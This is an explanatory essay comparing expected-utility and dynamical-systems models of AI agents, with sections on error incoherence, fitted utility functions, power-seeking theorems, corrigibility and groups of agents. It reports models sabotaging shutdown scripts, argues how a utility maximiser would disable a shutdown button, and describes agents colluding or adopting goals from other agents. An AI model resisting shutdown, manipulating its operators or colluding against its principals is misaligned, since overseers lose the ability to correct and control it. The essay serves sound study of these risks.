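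$$\frac{\text{number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer}}{\text{number of wrong answers}}.$$

Suppose that two models each answer ten questions many times:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same wrong answer every time | 5 | 1 |
| Accuracy on the other questions | 70% | 90% |
| Overall accuracy | 35% | 81% |
| Answers that differ from the usual one | 15% | 9% |
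| Error-incoherence | 0.23 | 0.47 |

The larger model changes its answer less often, but its score is twice as high because it is always wrong on fewer questions. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the data using four other measures: the entropy of the answers, how often two samples disagree, how often a sample differs from the usual answer, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three families, both on the hardest fifth of MMLU and on GPQA.

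Hägele and colleagues could reply that the score works as they designed it to, because a model that is right eight times out of nine isn't steadily pursuing a wrong answer when it errs. That seems correct, but the score may then rise only because the model has stopped making its consistent mistakes, even if its behaviour isn't becoming more erratic.

The result on reasoning length holds up better against this objection. On the questions with the longest reasoning, models were less accurate and the score rose. Under the formula above, the score would have fallen if the models had given a consistently wrong answer to more questions.

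Hägele and colleagues also report a small survey from 2023. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, which included how well a single fixed utility function would explain their behaviour. The more intelligent the first group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the second group tended to judge it. The survey measured how people see these entities, and a company may look incoherent because it pursues many goals at once.

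### A model that imitates an optimiser

In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) to copy an optimiser. The optimiser was a conventional program applied to a bowl-shaped function of four variables that curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. It started at random points and repeatedly took a step of length 0.005 straight downhill. The transformers, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned from 20,000 of its trajectories to predict the digits of the next step from the digits of the current position.

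Each trained model then started from 4,096 points and took 2,048 steps, using its own predictions throughout. Larger models followed the right path for longer and reached lower values of the function. As models grew, bias shrank much faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

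The models always chose their most probable digit, so two runs from the same starting point would be identical, and the variance must come from the different starting points. This makes the experiment close to a test of Flint's definition. By that definition, the larger models are the better optimising systems, because they bring the same wide range of starting points closer to the minimum. Their error-incoherence is higher, but it describes only the error that remains.

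The LessWrong critique objects that the smaller models' bias comes from a lack of ability, not from a tendency to pursue something else. A small model that loses the path and stops in the wrong place doesn't prefer that place. This is a good reason not to use the experiment to predict what goals a capable AI will have.

### How rare are optimisers among dynamical systems?

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect scattered errors. The current version of *The Hot Mess of AI* still includes their statement that systems that optimise a fixed loss (a function to be minimised) have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. A line in a plane has measure zero because it has no area, so a random point has zero probability of landing on it.

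Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as optimising. Suppose that two numbers $x$ and $y$ change at the rates

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=ax+by,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=cx+dy.$$

This rule moves straight down the slope of some fixed loss only if $b=c$. If we draw the four coefficients at random from a bell curve centred on zero, the chance that $b$ and $c$ are exactly equal is zero. But a quarter of these rules bring both numbers to zero from every starting point, and each of them has a Lyapunov function, so systems that reliably reach a target needn't be rare. The share of rules that do this falls quickly as the number of variables grows, which fits the researchers' further claim that a larger state space makes the problem harder.

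The rarity of optimisers among random systems is also weak evidence about trained systems. The LessWrong critique includes a reply written by Claude Opus 4.5, which notes that systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero, yet language models produce it. One of Hägele's co-authors agreed in the discussion and said this was the point, since developers have to work to get almost any interesting property. On this reading, the argument shows that optimisers need training, but not that training will fail to produce them.

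The second theoretical argument is more informative. Variance builds up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. If each step adds a random error with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance after 100 steps without correction is $100\sigma^2$. If each step also removes four-fifths of the error from earlier steps, as the square-root program roughly does near its target, the variance never exceeds about $1.04\sigma^2$. How well a language model stays on course over a long task therefore depends on whether it detects and corrects its own mistakes.

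### What the researchers changed

In the comments on the LessWrong critique, one of the researchers accepted part of it, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name for what they measured. They hadn't measured how few errors a model makes, or whether its errors within a single transcript are consistent with each other. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

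The blog post accompanying *The Hot Mess of AI* originally stated that language models are "dynamical systems, not optimizers". In the revised version, Hägele and colleagues add the qualifier "natively" to this claim. They now refer to the incoherence of errors instead of incoherence in general, describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent, and call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures. In a new paragraph on limitations, they explain that the method needs a well-defined right answer, which restricts what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals. The abstract in the paper's ICLR 2026 listing also uses the narrower term "error incoherence".

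Another LessWrong essay, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding about length but argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and would need different remedies. If so, two models with the same score could fail in different ways.

### Do language models have utility functions?

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues look for an optimiser more directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025). As Graham and colleagues describe it, they gave language models thousands of choices between two outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. They used a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each option varies at random around a mean. If option $A$ has mean $\mu_A$ and variance $\sigma_A^2$, the probability of choosing it over $B$ is

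$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a value. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $A$ 84% of the time. A good fit means that one set of numbers predicts most of the choices, which would be unlikely if many of them ran in cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved steadily with the size of the language model. This is better evidence for an optimiser than Shah's construction, because a few numbers predict many choices.

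The fit can be good even if many of the preferences aren't real. Some questions required a model to choose which country's citizens to save. The model had to name a country even if it had no preference, so its preferences would look complete whether or not they were. Without a preference, it might have been swayed by an irrelevant association with the country's name. When Ariba Khan and colleagues (2025) added a neutral option in *Randomness, Not Representation*, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

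Other researchers changed the options or the setting. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Elena Ajayi and colleagues tested whether a model that picks $A$ over $B$ also picks a version of $A$ with more of whatever made it attractive. Models at every capability level often did not. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Filip Trhlik and colleagues found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on its task. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman report that a model's stated preferences don't predict how it behaves on real tasks.

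A utility function can accommodate the second finding if utility depends on the task, but it then predicts less about tasks that are new to the model. The last finding is more serious, because a fitted utility function that predicts only a model's answers to questionnaires doesn't describe what the model will do.

A model can also appear to have a goal because its instructions are unclear. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script and kept working, which looks like self-preservation. In *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda showed that most of this resistance disappears if the prompt makes clear that shutdown takes priority over the task.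 A model with a strong preference for staying on should have resisted even with the clearer prompt.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) ask how fully a model uses its abilities when it has a goal. They test a model on the parts of a task, estimate from the results how well it could do on the whole task, and compare this with its actual performance. Most models fell short of what they could have achieved. The shortfall was fairly consistent from task to task, and prompts meant to motivate the models had only a moderate effect. This suggests that goal-directedness in these models is a matter of degree and isn't the same as ability.

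### How consistent are newer models?

Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models. Nobody seems to have directly replicated their work on models from 2026. Graham and colleagues test some 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, as well as Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, but they measure something different.

The researchers reasoned that a perfectly coherent agent may give different answers if a question is ambiguous or if it doesn't care about the answer, so they wrote 175 short questions for which neither should excuse inconsistent answers. One is whether it is all right to drive home after four beers, and another is what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself beyond its developers' control. Each model answered every question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the answers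 into groups so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from two different groups.

If a fraction $p_k$ of the answers falls into group $k$, the incoherence is the entropy

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k,$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of positions. An even split between two positions gives an $H$ of 0.69 nats, or two effective positions, while one dissenting answer in 20 gives 0.20 nats, or 1.22. The 16 frontier models averaged 0.06 nats, or about 1.06 positions. Depending on the model, between 71% and 94% of the questions produced a single position in all 20 answers.

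These figures make it hard to describe current models as generally incoherent. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Sonnet 4 switched between two options with almost every sample when asked about being disconnected, but the researchers had picked that question as one of those with the most variable answers. In the newer test, Sonnet 4 is among the models that rarely contradict themselves.

However, Graham and colleagues chose questions on which consistency was likely, and they acknowledge that their idea of a clear answer resembles what developers train models to give. The test would also miss rare contradictions, since each model gave only 20 answers per question. A consistent refusal counts as coherent, although the refusal may reflect a trained habit as much as a preference.

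### Staying on course over long tasks

Completing long tasks is a better test of an agent's sustained pursuit than repeating an answer. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated it at no less than 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

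A commenter on the LessWrong critique cites this trend as a reason to doubt that more capable models are less coherent. The two findings are compatible, because a model can fail far less often while a larger share of its remaining failures is random. But long horizons suggest that models correct many of their mistakes. If the chance of failure were the same for every hour of the task, a 16-hour horizon would mean a failure rate of only about 4% an hour.

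METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The measurements also refer to how long a human worker would take, so a model may finish in far fewer hours. Most importantly, the tasks come with a goal and a way to check success. A model that can pursue such a goal for a long time needn't have any goal of its own when the task is over.

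### Attractors in generated text

Language models also settle into patterns that nobody asked for. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhilin Wang and colleagues asked models to paraphrase a text, then repeatedly paraphrase the result. The text tended to end up alternating between two versions, a limit cycle like the thermostat's, even though most sentences can be rephrased in many ways.

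Anthropic (2025) describes something similar in *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4*. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, their conversations tended to drift towards consciousness, gratitude and spiritual themes. This sometimes happened even when the researchers had given the model a task. The dynamical description is useful here because it leads us to look for where a conversation ends up when it is unconstrained. To support the claim that the model wants such conversations, we would need to see it seek them out in other ways, such as by giving up something else to have one.

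A different prompt may lead to several attractors. The essay *from drift to hot mess failures variance in long horizon* interprets the variance in Hägele's study as runs of the same task ending in different "behavioural basins". It adds that a looser prompt can make a model more consistent by letting it fall back on a generic response, though that response may be wrong every time.

Some of the models in Graham's study fit this picture well. They are versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers fine-tuned on narrow data to produce bad behaviour. One, trained to write insecure code, took on five incompatible identities when asked 20 times to describe itself. Over all the questions, it averaged 0.89 nats, or about 2.4 positions. Another, whose training data matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was.

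Neither model is well described as one persona with one set of goals. Part of the insecure-code model's inconsistency may come from lost ability, since its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 94% to 78%. But the Hitler model's score on that test did not fall, and it was still less consistent than the frontier models. Graham and colleagues also made two versions of GPT-4.1 less consistent by training them on politically slanted answers about economics. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data returned consistency to its original level.

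## Which arguments about advanced AI depend on the choice of model?

Many arguments about advanced AI assume an agent that maximises expected utility. If future systems don't fit that model, some of these arguments fail, while others hold for any system that reliably reaches a target. Four of these arguments concern power-seeking, resistance to shutdown, the boundary between an agent and its world, and groups of agents.

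### Seeking power

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some intermediate aims, such as survival and acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this for optimal policies.

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one end state, or carry on, which lets it choose among three others. It cares only about which end state it reaches. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so carrying on is optimal with probability 3/4.

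The theorem itself doesn't require random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and another state gets it in the other eighteen. So even if we know that an agent's actual rewards favour shutdown, most rearrangements of them don't.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as

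$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\bigr],$$

where $V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from $s$ onwards under the reward function $R$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They subtract $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2. A state where it can either stay or move to one other state and remain there has power 2/3, which is the average of the better of two draws.

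These results cover optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent cares about its long-run average reward. If every state has a random reward and the agent cares only about the next reward, it is as likely to enter the shutdown state as the room leading to the other three.

Having more options isn't enough either; the theorem requires the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one, with only the labels of the states changed. To see why, suppose one action leads to outcome $x$ for certain, while another offers a choice between two lotteries over $y$ and $z$, with odds of 30:70 and 70:30. If two of the outcomes are worth 1 and the third is worth 0, the certain outcome is best in two of the three possible arrangements, although the other action offers more choices.

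*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with retargetability, which lets us translate the argument into the language of dynamical systems. Let $\theta$ be whatever sets a system's target. Suppose that for every $\theta$ that leads to shutdown, we can rearrange $\theta$ in $n$ ways that lead elsewhere, and that no two of these rearrangements ever produce the same setting. Then at least $n$ times as many settings lead elsewhere as lead to shutdown, however the system chooses. For example, a device with a dial numbered from 1 to 6 that shuts down only at 1 meets the condition with $n=5$.

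The argument doesn't apply to a rolling ball, because changing the ball's position or speed doesn't change where it stops. The ball resembles Turner and Tadepalli's "stubborn" chooser, which picks the same option for every $\theta$. Someone could retarget the ball by reshaping the valley, and most possible valleys have their lowest point away from any given spot. This is harmless, because a ball rolling towards some other spot won't push past a person who blocks it.

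The device with the dial is harmless for the same reason. It usually avoids shutdown, but it won't stop anyone from unplugging it. An optimal policy would stop them if it could and if being unplugged led to less reward. So without optimality, the argument needs a second premise from the dynamical model, that the system returns to its course when someone tries to stop it.

A trained policy might satisfy both premises. In this case the training process is retargetable, because a developer who changes the rewards gets a different policy. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the first room contains a key and a sword lies a few rooms away. An algorithm that can explore as far as the sword will train a policy that stays for the key if the key is worth more, or leaves if the sword is worth more. DQN, an older algorithm, explores so poorly that its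 policies never leave the first room, whatever the items are worth. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better training methods to be more retargetable, and policies trained with them to seek power more often, though they call part of this reasoning speculation.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and János Kramár apply the idea to an agent that meets a new situation after training. Under some simplifying assumptions, they show that the agent's choice in that situation is retargetable away from shutdown. The number of rearrangements grows with the number of states the agent could keep returning to if it stayed on.

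In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that none of this shows that AI would disempower humanity, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that this may be hard.

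Thorstad also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 30 states and the rest of the world has three, the same counting argument implies that about 91% of reward assignments favour Dreamland. A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then the danger would be easy to avoid. The defender could instead say that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike, but then we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states, including in the original argument. Dummy dimensions cause a similar problem for Flint's definition.

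Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks the claim may have little predictive value, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power until we know what the agent wants. The claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Part of the argument holds under both models. If a training process is retargetable, most of its settings produce systems that end up in states other than shutdown. The further claim that these systems would resist shutdown requires evidence about how they respond to interference. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls it an open question whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a bad outcome at all. It also notes Turner's own later argument that trained policies don't generally optimise their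 reward.

### Resisting correction

A robot that maximises expected utility may resist being shut down. Suppose it gets utility 10 if it finishes its work and 3 if someone presses a button that shuts it down. If there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button, the robot's expected utility is 6.5. If it can disable the button and doing so lowers its utility by 1, its expected utility rises to 9, so it disables the button. If shutting down had utility 12 instead of 3, the robot would have a reason to get somebody to press the button. It has no reason to interfere only if the two utilities are equal.

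To address this problem, Nate Soares and colleagues considered a correction term in *Corrigibility* (2015) that keeps the two expected utilities equal whatever the robot does before the button is pressed. The robot then gains nothing by causing or preventing a press, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to give a similar button to any machine it builds. In dynamical terms, nothing pushes the robot away from being correctable, but if an accident does, nothing brings it back.

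Elliott Thornley generalised the problem in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). He proved that agents meeting a few seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more. One possible solution is to drop completeness, the axiom that rules out preferential gaps like the one between the egg and the wedding album. In 2025, Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length.

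Suppose a machine makes five parts a day and has a 50% chance of running for a second day. By giving up one part, it can block the shutdown button and raise that chance to 90%:

| | Stopped after one day | Runs for two days | Expected number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Blocks the button | 4 | 9 | 8.5 |

A machine that maximises the expected number of parts blocks the button. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length, 5 parts with 4 and 10 with 9, so it leaves the button alone. The argument that an agent will resist shutdown therefore depends on a version of the expected-utility model in which the agent can compare a short run with a long one.

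The dynamical model doesn't imply that a system will resist shutdown either. A thermostat brings a room back to its target temperature after many disturbances, but it doesn't restore its own power if someone unplugs it. Similarly, a system with a wide basin of attraction may recover from every perturbation except shutdown.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses this second model to argue for optimism in an essay also called *Corrigibility* (2017). He calls an AI corrigible if, roughly, it helps people notice and fix its mistakes and stay in control of it. He claims that corrigibility forms a broad basin of attraction, because a nearly corrigible AI would help its operators remove its remaining faults. The AI wouldn't need a precise understanding of what they want, since even a rough one should be enough for it to know that they don't want it to deceive them.

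To establish this claim, one would first have to define the state. It would have to include the operators and what they know as well as the AI's current behaviour, because the claim is about how the AI changes as people retrain it or as it helps to design its successors. One would then have to show that correction outweighs whatever makes the AI less corrigible, across a region wide enough to include the systems that developers can build, and that this remains true as the AI becomes more capable.

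A toy model shows why these conditions matter. Let $x$ be how far an AI falls short of full corrigibility, from 0 to 1. Operators remove faults at the rate $x(1-x)$, because a worse AI has more faults to fix but helps less in finding them. Training the AI to get results makes existing faults worse at the rate $0.3x$, and new faults appear at a constant rate of 0.1. The total is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-x(1-x)+0.3x+0.1=(x-0.2)(x-0.5).$$

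An AI that starts at 0.4 improves until it reaches 0.2 and stays there, while one that starts at 0.6 gets steadily worse. If the 0.3 is raised to 0.4, the rate of change is positive for every $x$, so there is no basin and even an AI that starts out fully corrigible gets worse. I made these numbers up, but they show that a basin can exist without leading to full corrigibility, and that a modest change in training pressure can remove it.

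Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, rejects Christiano's optimism. He thinks goal-directed reasoning tends to oppose deference to correction, since an agent with almost any goal will achieve more of it if nobody changes that goal. In the toy model, this would be a further outward push that grows with the AI's ability to plan.

Another objection is that if operators judge the AI by whether it seems corrigible, training could just as well teach it to manipulate them. That state might also be stable, because operators don't correct faults they can't see. Christiano would presumably reply that an AI close enough to corrigible wouldn't want to manipulate them, but this assumes that it starts inside the basin of attraction around corrigibility.

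The two sides contradict each other less directly than they seem to, because Soares and Thornley describe what an agent with fixed preferences has reason to do, while Christiano describes how preferences change from one version to the next. An incentive to resist is one of the forces acting on that process. To know which way the system moves, we would have to measure the others too, which tests on a single version of a model can't do.

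### The boundary between agent and world

Both versions of the shutdown argument treat the button as outside the robot. In the standard expected-utility model, the world affects an agent only through observations, and the agent affects the world only through actions. A real robot is part of the physical world, so the two also affect each other in other ways. Its processor warms the room, and someone can open its case and change its memory.

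Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant set out the resulting problems in *Embedded Agency* (2018). An agent can't store a complete model of a world that includes itself. If it builds a more capable successor, it may be unable to check what the successor will do. Parts of the agent may start to pursue their own goals. It is also hard to say what it means for such an agent to consider an action that it won't take.

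Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the last problem with a program that must choose between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note. The program has access to its own code and searches for proofs about the result of each choice. Let $\varphi$ be the statement "if the program takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing". If the program finds a proof of $\varphi$, it takes the five.

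Suppose such a proof exists. The program finds it, takes the five and gets \$5, so the first half of $\varphi$ is true. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So if $\varphi$ is provable, it is true, and the program's proof system can prove this too. By Löb's theorem, which Levine explains in connection with cooperation between programs, whenever a system like this can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$", it can prove $\varphi$. The proof therefore exists, and a program that finds it takes the five dollars.

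The expected-utility formula avoids this problem only because the action is an input from outside the world model. Nothing in the model determines which action the agent takes, so we can ask what follows from each one.

Flint drops the boundary between agent and environment and treats the robot, its memory and the room as one physical system. This makes some risks easier to describe. For example, a flipped bit that reverses the robot's goal is an ordinary change of state in this system, whereas in the standard model it happens to something that isn't part of the world.

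But without the boundary, there are no choices. A deterministic rule for the whole system allows only one next state from each state, so "What if the robot had taken the ten?" isn't a question about the system's trajectory. We can ask what would happen if someone outside the system moved the robot's hand, which is how Kenton's tests with the mouse work. But then we have to decide which variable counts as the robot's action, and this brings back the boundary. The robot also can't run this test on itself, because it is part of the system.

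The claim that an AI might alter its own memory or goals can be made in either model, though it is clearer in the dynamical one. Claims about what an AI should do, or how much better it could have done, require the expected-utility model.

### Groups of agents

We might build AI systems that each do what their owners want and still be unhappy with the result. In Levine's version of this concern, competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI that they don't understand. Large institutions have stayed roughly aligned with human interests because they consist of humans. Levine warns that if companies and armies came to consist mostly of AI agents, their goals could drift away from what people value.

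The expected-utility version of the premise is that each member of the group does the best it can, given what the others do. The dynamical-systems version is that the group has an attractor. We need both versions to see the problem. Suppose AI agents at many companies can either check one another's work or skip the checks. When a fraction $x$ of them check, each agent that checks gets $4x$, because checks are useful only if others make them too. Each agent that skips gets 1. If all the agents check, each gets 4, so everyone is better off than if they all skip.

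If 20% check at first, they get 0.8 each, less than those that skip. Agents switch to skipping until nobody checks, and all of them get 1. If 30% check at first, they get 1.2 each and the others join them. The system has two attractors with a tipping point at 25%, and a group can settle in the one that every member considers worse. Which one it settles in depends on where the group starts, so we can't predict it from the agents' utility functions alone.

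Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, study groups that mix utility maximisers with "willed" agents, which choose a target state and always take the action expected to bring them closest to it, whatever the payoffs. In a game like the one above, if the share of agents committed to cooperating exceeds the tipping point, the utility maximisers cooperate too. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives a higher payoff, the committed agents only keep cooperation from disappearing, and the utility maximisers exploit them.

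Huang and colleagues also simulated hunters on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. A hunter could catch a hare alone for a reward of 1, or join others to catch a stag for a reward of 5 each. When a stag required only two hunters, adding committed stag hunters lowered the group's payoff, because the utility maximisers could already catch stags without them. When it required five or six, each added committed hunter raised the payoff. With seven or more, a few committed hunters made no difference, and the group needed a critical mass of them. An agent that heads for a fixed target can therefore be better for a group than one that keeps recalculating, depending on how many agents the task requires.

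Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) seems to avoid many of these problems. Drexler argues that advanced AI need not be a single agent with long-term goals. It could consist of many services, each with a limited task, such as translating a text, designing a part or testing another service. A program that identifies faces in photographs, for example, has no long-term goal that would lead it to resist shutdown.

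This is a good answer to arguments that assume one expected-utility maximiser, but a weaker answer to the dynamical version, because a collection of services can have an attractor that no service represents as a goal. Levine's example of a content recommender shows how this could begin. The company wants to benefit its users but measures success by how long they stay, so content that makes people angry or anxious can score well. If the company adds a service that writes such content and another that retrains the recommender on the results, the whole system may keep making users angrier even though each service does its limited task correctly.

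Groups can also cause harm by cooperating too well. The note-taking program goes wrong because of Löb's theorem, which also allows two programs to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Levine describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, that proof exists, so they do. If the proof system is sound, FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

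Levine warns that programs able to read one another's code could use that transparency to collude undetectably against the people they work for. AI agents have already adopted harmful goals from one another by simpler means. In the July 2026 attack on the website Hugging Face, hundreds of agents took on a goal that came from another AI agent rather than from a human. Drexler's services would be safer than these agents only if their limits also prevented them from passing goals to one another.

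### Choosing a model for each question

| Question | Model that suits it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will the system reach the same outcome if someone interferes? | Dynamical system | We can test for a basin of attraction without knowing the system's goal. |
| What will it do with new options or unfamiliar risks? | Expected utility, if a utility function fits | An attractor doesn't rank outcomes that the system has never approached. |
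| Does it have a reason to block a shutdown button? | Expected utility, with or without completeness | The answer depends on how it compares being shut down with staying on. |
| Will later versions remain correctable? | Dynamical system | The preferences themselves change from one version to the next. |
| Which action should it take? | Expected utility | We have to compare actions that it won't take. |
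| What could damage the agent or change its goal? | Dynamical system | The agent's memory and hardware are part of the state. |
| Where will a group of agents settle? | Both | Utilities determine who gains by switching, and the starting point can determine which attractor the group reaches. |
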